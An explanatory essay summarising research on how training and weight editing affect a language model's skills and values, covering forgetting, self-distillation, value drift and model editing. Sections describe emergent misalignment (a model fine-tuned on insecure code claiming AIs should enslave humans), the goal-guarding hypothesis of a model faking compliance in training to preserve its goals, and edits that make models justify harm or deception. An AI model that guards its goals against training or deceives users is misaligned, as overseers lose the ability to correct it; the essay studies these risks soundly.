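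If forgetting depends on KL divergence, supervised fine-tuning should also cause little of it when the examples are chosen to stay close to the old network. For the digits, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal could calculate which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the old network's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. So how much a network forgets seems to depend much more on the outputs it ends up with than on the algorithm used to train it.

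### Why on-policy training stays close

On-policy training can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Let p be the old model's distribution over answers to one problem, and let p(S) be its chance of answering correctly. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives q*(y) = p(y)/p(S). For any distribution q that is always correct,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) − log p(S).

The last term is the same for every such q, and KL(q‖q*) is zero only when q equals q*. Therefore, of all the distributions that give only correct answers, q* is the closest to the original model's, and it keeps the model's own correct answers in their old proportions.

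Suppose the old model solves a problem 40% of the time and explains its working in 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong.

| New behaviour | Correct with explanation | Correct without explanation | Divergence from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct answers, in their old proportions | 90% | 10% | 0.92 |
| Answers in the style of a terse textbook | 0% | 100% | 3.22 |

Both new models solve the problem every time, but only one of them still explains.

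*RL's Razor* proves that policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, converge to the closest always-correct policy under certain conditions. One condition is that the available policies form a convex set, meaning any blend of two available policies is also available. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this, so the theorem describes an ideal case. The theorem's measure of closeness is the divergence with the two networks swapped, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment.

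Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in making wrong answers less likely. To see which difference mattered, the researchers trained the chemistry model with an on-policy method that only reinforced right answers, and with an offline method that also penalised wrong ones. The on-policy method behaved like full reinforcement learning, and the offline method behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

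### Where the pattern breaks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) independently found that on-policy data protects old abilities, but their results fit the KL explanation less well. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two safety tests.

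Supervised fine-tuning on the puzzle raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's puzzle score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its performance elsewhere by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. In a test of general conversation, the model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training, 0% after supervised fine-tuning on the puzzle, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning. The preference for explaining shows up in conversation, so a developer who used supervised fine-tuning in this way could lose the model's general conversational ability along with that preference.

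In two smaller models, Chen and colleagues compared forgetting with the KL divergence from the old model. The correlation was only 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. Reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in every case. But between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the old model's own correct answers and one on a larger model's answers, the order was often wrong. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the higher divergence forgot less:

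| Model and new task | Old model's own answers: divergence / loss | Larger model's answers: divergence / loss | Reinforcement learning: divergence / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, puzzle | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, puzzle | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

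The loss at a given divergence also varies a good deal between tasks. The Qwen model lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0 on general knowledge, but less than one point at 34.9 on the puzzle. This variation and the use of only 100 examples to estimate each divergence partly explain the low correlation. A developer can use the measure to compare versions trained on the same task, but no single value is safe for every task.

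The poor results from the model's own answers are surprising, because by the algebra above those answers are the closest possible target. This probably happened because the researchers drew only five answers to each question, all before training began, so the network learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. When they drew new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. On-policy data apparently has to be redrawn during training, but not necessarily at every step.

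On-policy training also has limits, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with a probability curve that has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the second peak starts fairly near the new task, reinforcement learning moves it there and leaves the old peak alone, while supervised fine-tuning takes probability from the old peak. When the second peak starts further away, reinforcement learning begins to cause forgetting too. If the model starts with only one peak, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. So the developer's model would probably be safest if it could already do some of the mathematics.

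Forgotten abilities may also still be in the weights. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored such abilities.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks the developer has only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on-policy from examples. The same model plays both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question x together with an example answer c, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's, reducing

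KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) ).

(In practice, the divergence with teacher and student swapped worked better.)

Self-distillation depends on the teacher being both good at the task and close to the old model. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems on its own and all of them when its prompt included an example answer. With the example, its divergence from the old model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples. When the researchers trained one model on three skills in turn, self-distillation kept each skill while adding the next, whereas supervised fine-tuning lost each skill soon after training moved to the next one.

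One of their experiments measured something close to the preference for explaining. They took a model that reasons at length before it answers and trained it on medical data that contained no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation shortened the average only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%. The teacher still reasoned in its usual way after reading a short answer, so the student learned the medical material without losing much of its habit of reasoning at length.

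The student can also pick up unwanted habits from the teacher. It sometimes began an answer with a phrase like "Based on the text" when it had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens in training mostly fixed this, but Shenfeld and colleagues call the fix a heuristic. The method also takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and it worked poorly for turning a model that doesn't reason step by step into one that does.

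In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) replaced the example answer with feedback on the student's own attempt, such as an error message from a program, or with a correct solution from another attempt. They call the method SDPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming and tested it on four other tasks. They compared SDPO with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to each question and compares their rewards.

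| Score | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (trained) | 27.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| Following instructions | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Hard user requests | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Average of the four untrained tasks | 43.5 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 42.4 |

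SDPO learned the most and forgot the least on average, though it beat GRPO by only 0.6 points on the untrained tasks. The averages don't show that knowledge hardly changed while creative writing scores fell by 19% to 35%. Another model judged the writing, so those scores depend on style and choice as well as skill. A preference like the one for explaining may behave more like the writing scores than like knowledge.

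### When self-distillation forgets more

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested SDPO on a longer sequence of mathematics, science, tool use and then programming. SDPO learned quickly at first, raising the competition mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and the tool-use score had dropped to 9.9%, far below where it began. When the teacher followed the student's weights more quickly, the model collapsed altogether after the third task. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

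Wang, Zhao and colleagues also prove why on-policy training isn't enough. Among all policies with a given success rate, one is closest to the old model. A self-distilled student is trained to match its teacher instead. The teacher's extra divergence from the old model equals its expected divergence from that closest policy, summed over the tokens of an answer. In the example above, suppose the teacher has seen a terse solution and now explains only half of its correct answers. By the same algebra as before, its divergence from the old model is 1.43 instead of 0.92. The student learns the terse style along with the mathematics, even though no reward favoured it. *iSDFT* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the original method treats the teacher as the complete target when it could use the teacher only as a guide to the direction of improvement.

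Tasks very similar to the training data and tasks very different from it mostly improved. The damage was greatest on tasks in between, which were apparently close enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit. It is hard to guess where conversations about explaining and recommending would fall on this scale.

One weight edit repaired the damage fairly well. Wang, Zhao and colleagues averaged the mathematics-trained weights with the old ones, which is task arithmetic with λ = ½. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions had dropped from 62.9% to 58.7%, and averaging brought it back to 62.3%. Another version also kept only the 16 largest components of the change to each weight matrix. It recovered most of the lost logic score and kept much of the gain in mathematics. Both repairs need the old weights, so a developer who has stored them has options besides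 undoing the training.

Zhu and colleagues found a different weakness when they tested self-distillation from example answers on four models. After training on tool use, it preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning in three of the four, but it often learned less. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, old abilities were unchanged on average, while the tool-use score fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. A network that fails to learn the new task may forget less for that reason, so a fair comparison requires methods that reach the same gain.

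Uemura and Suzuki's theory is more favourable to self-distillation, but it assumes that the teacher receives hints only about the hard steps. Training then changes the student only at those steps. A complete worked solution, with its own style and order, is a less selective hint.

### When a model acquires its values

None of these results directly measures whether values survive. Reinforcement learning could preserve every skill and still change which answers a model favours.

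Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the views that models expressed during training. They took four Llama and Qwen models fresh from pre-training and fine-tuned them to follow instructions, using either real conversations with a chatbot or artificial task instructions. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

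Supervised fine-tuning changed these views early and sometimes by a lot. Training the smallest Llama model on the real conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on the artificial instructions hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both shifts were toward the most common stance in the training data. About 72% of the relevant examples in the first dataset were neutral, and 67% in the second were supportive, although people use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

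The next stage was preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms: PPO, which trains a model of the preferences and then uses it as a reward; DPO, which learns directly from the pairs; and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. They call the resulting changes minimal, which is fair for abortion, where no probability moved by more than 0.13. The description fits climate change less well, because the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO.

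Much of this stability comes from the data, because the better and worse answers usually expressed the same view and differed mainly in style. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs with opposite views and marked the supportive one as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO still left it unchanged. They attribute PPO's result to its penalty for diverging from the earlier model, and weaker penalties did allow larger changes. For skills, Chen and colleagues found that such a penalty made little difference in most cases, so on-policy training alone may protect values less reliably than skills.

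These models had never learned to hold a conversation before supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment shows how they acquired their values more than how well they kept them. The developer's model in the running example, by contrast, already has settled preferences.

### Training against an existing preference

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* comes closer to that case. The study first trained eleven versions of a Llama model whose agreement with the majority views of US Democrats, rather than Republicans, ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. It then trained each version further on different mixtures of the two sides' answers.

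A second round of supervised fine-tuning replaced the old preference with the one in the new data. All eleven versions agreed equally with both sides when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. With DPO, the models kept more of the old preference. A balanced mixture left them near where they had started, and reversing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. When the training included GRPO, some of the models never returned to the middle, whatever the mixture.

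GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. If it samples five answers per question and the model gives one side's answer 99% of the time, all five will agree in about 95% of cases, and GRPO will learn nothing from them. With a 90% preference, this happens 59% of the time. A strong preference is therefore hard for GRPO to change, which helps if the developer wants to keep it but is a problem if they want to remove it.

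The models' general abilities did not change systematically with the political mixture, so the usual accuracy tests would not have detected these shifts. The preferences also persisted through distillation into smaller models, even when the distillation data contained no opinion questions.

Whether the model keeps its preference for explaining probably depends as much on the content of the mathematics data as on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers does not directly train the model to stop explaining, whereas supervised fine-tuning on terse solutions does, and on this evidence it could replace the old preference quickly. But expressed political views are easier to measure than goals, and a model might change its survey answers without changing its goals.

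### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can make a model misaligned even when the data don't mention values. In the best-known example, from *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

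Training on the same kind of insecure code did not produce the effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on the original examples seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that would deceive its users, and applied it elsewhere. A developer checking a dataset should therefore consider what sort of assistant would write the answers, as well as what topics they cover.

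Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with a much smaller change to the weights. They fine-tuned a single rank-one adapter, which, like ROME's edit, adds a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix. All the other weights stayed the same.

This is hard to reconcile with the same-weights answer. As with the toxicity vectors, the direction of the change matters more than its size, and training data can move the weights in a direction that affects behavior in many situations at once.

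It is less clear how often ordinary training does this. These researchers chose harmful data, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that even harmful data produces the effect unreliably. Correct mathematics solutions are much less likely to suggest a deceptive assistant. Still, a developer who tested the new model only on mathematics could not notice a broader change, so the tests should include open-ended questions far from the training task.

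### The goal-guarding hypothesis

In the cases so far, the network has no influence over how training changes it. A sufficiently capable model might know that it is in training and behave in ways it expects will protect its goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the term "goal-guarding hypothesis" for the idea that this would work.

Suppose a robot cares about planting trees, but training rewards it only for stacking bricks. If it planted trees instead, training would change it. So it stacks bricks as well as it can, expecting to plant trees once training is over. The hypothesis is that it would still care about planting trees after training.

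In the strict form, which Carlsmith calls crystallization, the goal stops changing. The robot already stacks bricks as well as it can, so its goal causes no errors for training to correct. In a looser form, the goal changes, but not enough to remove the robot's reason for playing along. For example, the robot might end up caring about gardens more than trees, and its original self might still consider that much better than caring only about bricks.

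Carlsmith is sceptical of the strict form, with good reason. The robot is still getting better at stacking, so training is changing its weights. A direct liking for neat stacks may improve its performance more than working out each time how a stack will eventually help the trees. Changes that improve stacking can alter the goal of helping the trees, unless that goal is stored in weights that stacking never uses. Training also doesn't keep this particular goal fixed, because a robot that secretly cared about seashells would have the same reason to stack bricks and would earn the same reward.

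The two-weight network in the distillation example gives some support to the strict form, because the weight that no input tested did not change. But the weights of a deep network are rarely so separate, and the evidence on forgetting shows that behaviour can change without any training pressure on it. The looser form is more plausible, particularly for on-policy training, which tends to end close to the old model. How much change an agent would tolerate depends on its goal, and some goals may be worth little to it once they are slightly wrong.

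*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* measured how well preferences survive training that opposes them. It fine-tuned models with political preferences of varying strength on the opposing side's answers. An average of 20% to 84% of answers switched sides, depending on the models' training history. The range was 20% to 28% when the earlier stages of training had all favoured the same side, and 35% to 83% when a later stage had reversed the original preference. Two models with the same preference can therefore differ in how easily further training will change it.

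The study wasn't designed to make these models protect their preferences, so its figures are a baseline for goal-guarding, not a test of it. The figures are also based on answers to questions on the same topics as the training data, so a model that had truly changed its preferences would get the same score as one that merely gave the answers training rewarded. To tell them apart, a developer would have to observe what the model chooses in situations that don't resemble its training.

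## Editing weights by formula

An edit by formula should affect less of the model's behavior than further training, because the formula minimizes changes in how the model responds to usual inputs. The developer could use edits to correct individual mathematical errors, such as a misattributed theorem, and might expect the model's preference for explaining to stay unchanged. The scores that researchers usually report for edits do little to test that expectation.

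### Success, generalization and locality

Researchers mostly score edits in three ways. Success, or efficacy, is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it gives that answer when the prompt is reworded. Locality, or specificity, is how often it still gives its old answers about unedited subjects. After an edit that makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris, researchers might test locality by asking it where another Seattle landmark is.

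In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) used AlphaEdit, the successor to ROME, to make 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The edits came from CounterFact, a standard collection of deliberately false statements. Success rose from 7.8% to 99.3% and generalization from 10.6% to 93.4%, while locality fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. With 2,000 edits from another collection, zsRE, locality barely changed (31.9% to 32.9%). The collections differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that CounterFact's locality questions concern subjects closely related to the edited one. Locality scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used.

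The questions used to test edited models are almost always about facts. Someone who edits a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris has no reason to check whether the model has also become more tolerant of deception. The tests also tend to look at only the first word or two of an answer, but two models can start with the same word and then continue quite differently.

Even a high success score can be misleading. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that models edited to complete "X is" with a new answer tend to give the same answer after "X is not". The edit may only have made the model associate the subject with the new answer. An edit meant to strengthen the preference for explaining could likewise make the model talk more about explanations without making it choose to explain more often.

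### Comparing whole answers

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects without specifying them in advance. They sorted prompts into groups and collected free-form answers from a model before and after a change. For each group, a language model read 20 answers from each version and wrote a hypothesis about how the two sets differed. A second language model then used the hypothesis to rate which version had probably written each new, unlabelled answer. The researchers counted the hypothesis as validated if these ratings separated the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of tests.

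They applied this to three changes. One was reasoning distillation, which trained a Llama model on worked reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Another was a series of ten factual edits with ROME. The last was "unlearning", in which fine-tuning made a Llama model forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Reasoning distillation | Ten ROME edits | Unlearning |
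|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: statements about personality, beliefs and aims | 135 | 108 | 41 | 0 |
| BOLD: openings of Wikipedia sentences about people and groups | 50 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 10.0 |
| TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

On the Persona prompts, which come closest to testing values, the edits changed much less than distillation did. But they produced more validated differences than distillation on BOLD and the same number on TruthfulQA, and the differences on those two sets were about as easy to detect as those from distillation.

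The edits changed trivial facts. One gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died. Afterwards the model often strayed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also tended to treat statements about personality as items on a psychological questionnaire, possibly because the edits used question-like prompts.

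The edited model's ethical answers also shifted. It more often endorsed dominance and maximising utility, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception. In response to statements about an AI escaping its test environment, it wrote about imprisonment. The usual one-token test asks the model whether it agrees with a statement and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This test detected almost none of these changes. The average shift was about 0.015 across the 135 categories and about 0.01 for the statements about escape. A developer who used a forced choice to test the preference for explaining could miss such a change.

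The distilled model moved in nearly the opposite direction. It described itself as an AI without personal goals, supported human supervision and rejected harm more consistently. Pope and colleagues suggest that these traits came from DeepSeek's own training. The change is still drift, though many developers would welcome it. On the Persona prompts, distillation did worse at keeping the original model's dispositions, good or bad.

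There are several reasons not to read the table as a ranking of methods:

- The changes were of very different sizes. Distillation taught a new way of reasoning, while the edits taught ten facts.
- Distillation started from Llama 3.1 and the edits from Llama 3.
- Each hypothesis about the edits got 200 ratings, compared with 120 for distillation, so the test could detect subtler differences in the edited model.
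- The counts depend on the model that does the rating. When a Gemini model replaced the original one, the average count across the three prompt sets fell from 29.3 to 14.0 for the edits but stayed at about 53 for distillation.
- The edits were not especially clean. Locality averaged only 0.80 afterwards, and ROME was designed for single edits.

The ethical shift is also somewhat uncertain, because it comes from a language model's summary of the validated hypotheses, and Pope and colleagues did not test the summary's themes separately. A validated hypothesis often combines several differences, some of which may not be real.

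The change in the unlearning column was a fine-tuning run, and it produced no validated differences on the Persona prompts, even with 400 ratings per hypothesis. The comparison is loose because the run involved an older model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that editing by formula has local effects and training does not.

### Edits aimed at values

If factual edits can shift values by accident, perhaps an edit could also change a value on purpose, or restore one that training had weakened. *CounterMoral* tests deliberate changes with more than 1,200 moral judgments from four ethical traditions. An edit might make the model say that cheating on an exam demonstrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The new answers contradict common opinion so that the model is unlikely to give them before the edit.

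The study compares ROME with low-rank fine-tuning, single-layer fine-tuning, and two methods that don't change the model's weights. Those two are SERAC, which passes relevant questions to a separate model, and IKE, which puts examples of the edit in the prompt. The scores below are for GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the best possible score is 1.

| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
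|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME scores low on reworded actions because its edits spread only to inputs close to the key. "Bending the rules during an exam" may overlap very little with "cheating on an exam". A person who changed their mind about cheating would apply the new view to both, but ROME seems to have changed only the model's verdict on a phrase, rather than the value behind it.

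*CounterMoral* offers one explanation, that moral reasoning is spread more widely through the weights than factual knowledge is. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the methods differ in much more than how many weights they change. The poor result for single-layer fine-tuning is also weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. The study used a version called FT-L. Yang and colleagues found that FT-L also fails almost completely at factual edits, because it trains only on the last token of the answer.

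All five methods tested in *CounterMoral* scored almost perfectly on locality. The usual locality measure had given identical scores throughout, so the study measured how much the probability of a judgment changed for similar actions. A word that was very unlikely both before and after the edit would pass this test whatever else had changed. *CounterMoral* also describes its locality prompts as limited.

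*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that editing a language model's response to one moral scenario could shift its moral accuracy across many others, in either direction. The edits hardly changed general abilities. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model edited with ROME, scores on two tests of knowledge and two of reasoning all stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of their original values, so someone who ran only such tests would have concluded that the edit was local.

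These results conflict less than they seem to. *CounterMoral* tests whether a particular verdict carries over to a new wording, while Huang and colleagues test whether answers change in general. An edit can fail to transfer the intended judgment and still change others. The models also differ in that GPT2-XL only continues text, whereas most of the models in the later study had learned to act as assistants. Editing an assistant may affect its character as a whole. That would resemble emergent misalignment, which a rank-one change to a single matrix can also produce. However, a restricted form of fine-tuning had similarly broad effects, so the breadth was not specific to editing by formula.

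Getting a model to reproduce professional judgment is harder than getting it to give a one-word verdict. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a Llama model score business proposals as each of nine experts had scored them. AlphaEdit raised exact matches from 17.9% to 27.9% and reduced the share of scores off by two or more points from 54.3% to 41.6%.

AlphaEdit did better than low-rank fine-tuning for five of the nine experts, but never by more than five percentage points. For one expert whose scores were far from the model's own, fine-tuning reached 45.9% and editing only 20.3%. Editing apparently works as a small adjustment to a model already close to the target. Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of judgment often isn't localized enough to edit, or is only partly so.

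Adding the experts' own descriptions of their criteria to the edits lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The experts wrote the descriptions after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising, or their real criteria may be hard to put into words. Either way, this is a problem for anyone who wants to write a goal into a network, because an edit needs a statement of the goal, and that statement may leave out much of what the goal does in practice.

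### Damage from long sequences

Errors accumulate over successive edits. Suppose each edit causes an expected squared disturbance d on usual inputs. After T edits, the total is about Td if the changes point in unrelated directions, but it approaches T²d if they all point the same way. For 1,000 edits, the total is about 1,000d in the first case and approaches 1,000,000d in the second.

AlphaEdit is the best-known attempt to prevent this. It collects the layer's inputs for knowledge that should stay the same and makes them the columns of a matrix K₀. It then allows only changes of the form ΔP, where P projects onto directions that never occur in K₀, so that PK₀ = 0. (These directions are called the null space.) It follows that

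(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer's outputs for all the collected inputs stay exactly the same, no matter how many edits of this kind anyone makes.

AlphaEdit's guarantee is stronger than ROME's, but it requires different data. ROME inverts C, the average of xxᵀ over usual inputs, which is possible only if those inputs span every direction, whereas AlphaEdit needs directions in which they have no component. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), there are typically none, so in practice AlphaEdit uses directions in which the inputs are small. It also has to estimate those directions from a finite sample, according to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), so inputs from other text may not be small in them.

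The small layer from the earlier worked example shows that protecting one direction completely can increase the average disturbance. There C had entries 4 and 1, and the edit had to change the output for (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (2, 0). If we treat the second direction as empty, the rows of the change are (0, 1) and (0, −1). This gives the required output and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. But the second direction isn't empty, and the expected squared disturbance is 2.0, compared with 1.6 for ROME's edit.

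Something similar seems to happen in language models. *BetaEdit* measured how much AlphaEdit disturbed the knowledge it was supposed to protect. The disturbance grew with the number of edits and was often greater than that caused by MEMIT, an older extension of ROME that inserts many facts at once.

Suresh and Hariharan extended the AlphaEdit experiments to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most tested in the original experiments, and declined after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also damaged performance on general tasks and on a test of when a model refuses requests. Refusal is the closest thing to a value in these experiments, but it deteriorated along with general competence, so it is hard to say whether the model lost a disposition or was becoming less capable overall.

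*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the breakdown of models after many edits to changes in the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effects. Over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to a Llama 3 model, these directions rotated far from their original alignment, and the model's general abilities collapsed at about the same time.

Some models break down after far fewer edits. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 3,000 AlphaEdit edits lowered a Llama model's average score on general tasks from 57.3 to 54.7, but lowered a Mistral model's from 44.8 to 15.1 and a Qwen model's from 58.5 to 16.3. A developer who makes a handful of corrections needn't worry about collapse on this scale, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't make testing unnecessary.

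### Whether later training erases an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it. They would want the next round of mathematics training to preserve an edit that had repaired the preference for explaining, and to remove one that had done harm.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training methods. Edits generally decayed, even though the later training was unrelated to the edited facts. The table gives the success rate of 1,000 edits from zsRE before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

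| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After low-rank fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

How well edits survive fine-tuning varies widely. Full fine-tuning left the edits in GPT-J almost intact and destroyed most of those in Llama 2. AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's, especially in Llama 2 and in larger batches.

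Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training changes the edit because the edit lies in the null space. Ordinary text hardly uses those directions, so the training loss doesn't penalise changes to them. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gradient step on a linear layer changes the weights only in directions that its inputs contain. If the training data never used those directions, training would leave the edit unchanged.

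Another possibility is that training changes the inputs that reach the edited layer. In its simplest form, an AlphaEdit edit for key k responds to k through its component Pk. If training in earlier layers shifts the key by δ, the size of the edit's effect changes by the fraction

(Pk · δ) / ‖Pk‖²,

which can be as large as ‖δ‖/‖Pk‖. The smaller the component that the edit relies on, the more a given shift can matter, and AlphaEdit relies on small components by design.

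One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, all of them successful, and then fine-tuned different parts of the model. Training only the edited layers reduced the success rate to 57.8%. Training only the other layers reduced it to 60.3%, even though the edited weights had not changed. But training every layer left 90.6% of the edits working. Cheng and colleagues think this is because each layer changes more when fewer layers are trained.

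Erasing an edit doesn't necessarily bring back what it replaced. In one case, the original model gave Paris as the city where an artist worked, and an edit changed this to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. If preferences behave the same way, later training could leave a model with neither the edited preference nor the original one. Cheng and colleagues tested only facts, and preferences may not be equally fragile. But a developer who relies on an edit to keep a preference in place should test for it again after every round of training.

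### When fine-tuning is the better editor

Yang and colleagues' discovery about the order of training steps removed the main reason for thinking that fine-tuning is bad at editing. To find the best place to make the change, they then took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and separately trained each of 160 locations, five in each of 32 layers, on 1,000 facts.

The model could learn the facts through training at almost any location. This is a problem for methods that first locate where a fact is stored, because a model may be able to learn a fact in a different place from where it stores it. Location mattered much more for side effects. Training one narrow matrix, usually in a later layer, preserved general abilities best, while training several layers at once or the whole network disrupted them. This localized fine-tuning gave the following results after 3,000 edits from zsRE.

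| Method | Success | Success when reworded | General ability (57.3 before) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| Localized fine-tuning | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.3 |

AlphaEdit's success rate is far below the 94.5% that Suresh and Hariharan obtained with 2,000 edits from the same collection. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because Yang and colleagues made the model write the whole answer by itself, whereas the conventional test gives it the correct earlier tokens and has it predict only the next one.

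The method also scaled well. After 100,000 edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, its success rate was 99.8%, and the model's general ability score had fallen only from 64.8 to 62.5. The success rate on reworded questions was lower, at 57.6%. The older methods would be hard to run at this size because they need large matrices computed in advance.

The comparison favours fine-tuning in one way, because fine-tuning cycles through all the facts together, while the formula-based methods take them in sequence and never return to the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues propose adding each new fact to the collection and fine-tuning again. This is practical because the runs take little compute and corrections rarely have to take effect one at a time, but it requires keeping every earlier correction. Fine-tuning also didn't win every test. On CounterFact, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters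 gave the new answer to 11.8% of reworded prompts after fine-tuning, compared with 40.9% after MEMIT.

Fine-tuning can also handle changes that don't fit into one sentence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses AlphaEdit to replace the object in a statement about a subject, but implants more complicated facts by training on artificial news articles, textbooks and academic papers. This training has a locality problem too, because without extra precautions the model brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

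These results leave rather little distinction between editing and training. A formula can keep a change small and confined, but a developer can also train just one matrix, which often works better for facts. Formula edits don't particularly support the same-weights answer, since even ten edits to a model of 8 billion parameters were enough to shift its free-form responses. They don't establish the no-difference answer either, because the choice of matrix, the batch size and the order of the facts greatly affected what the model lost.

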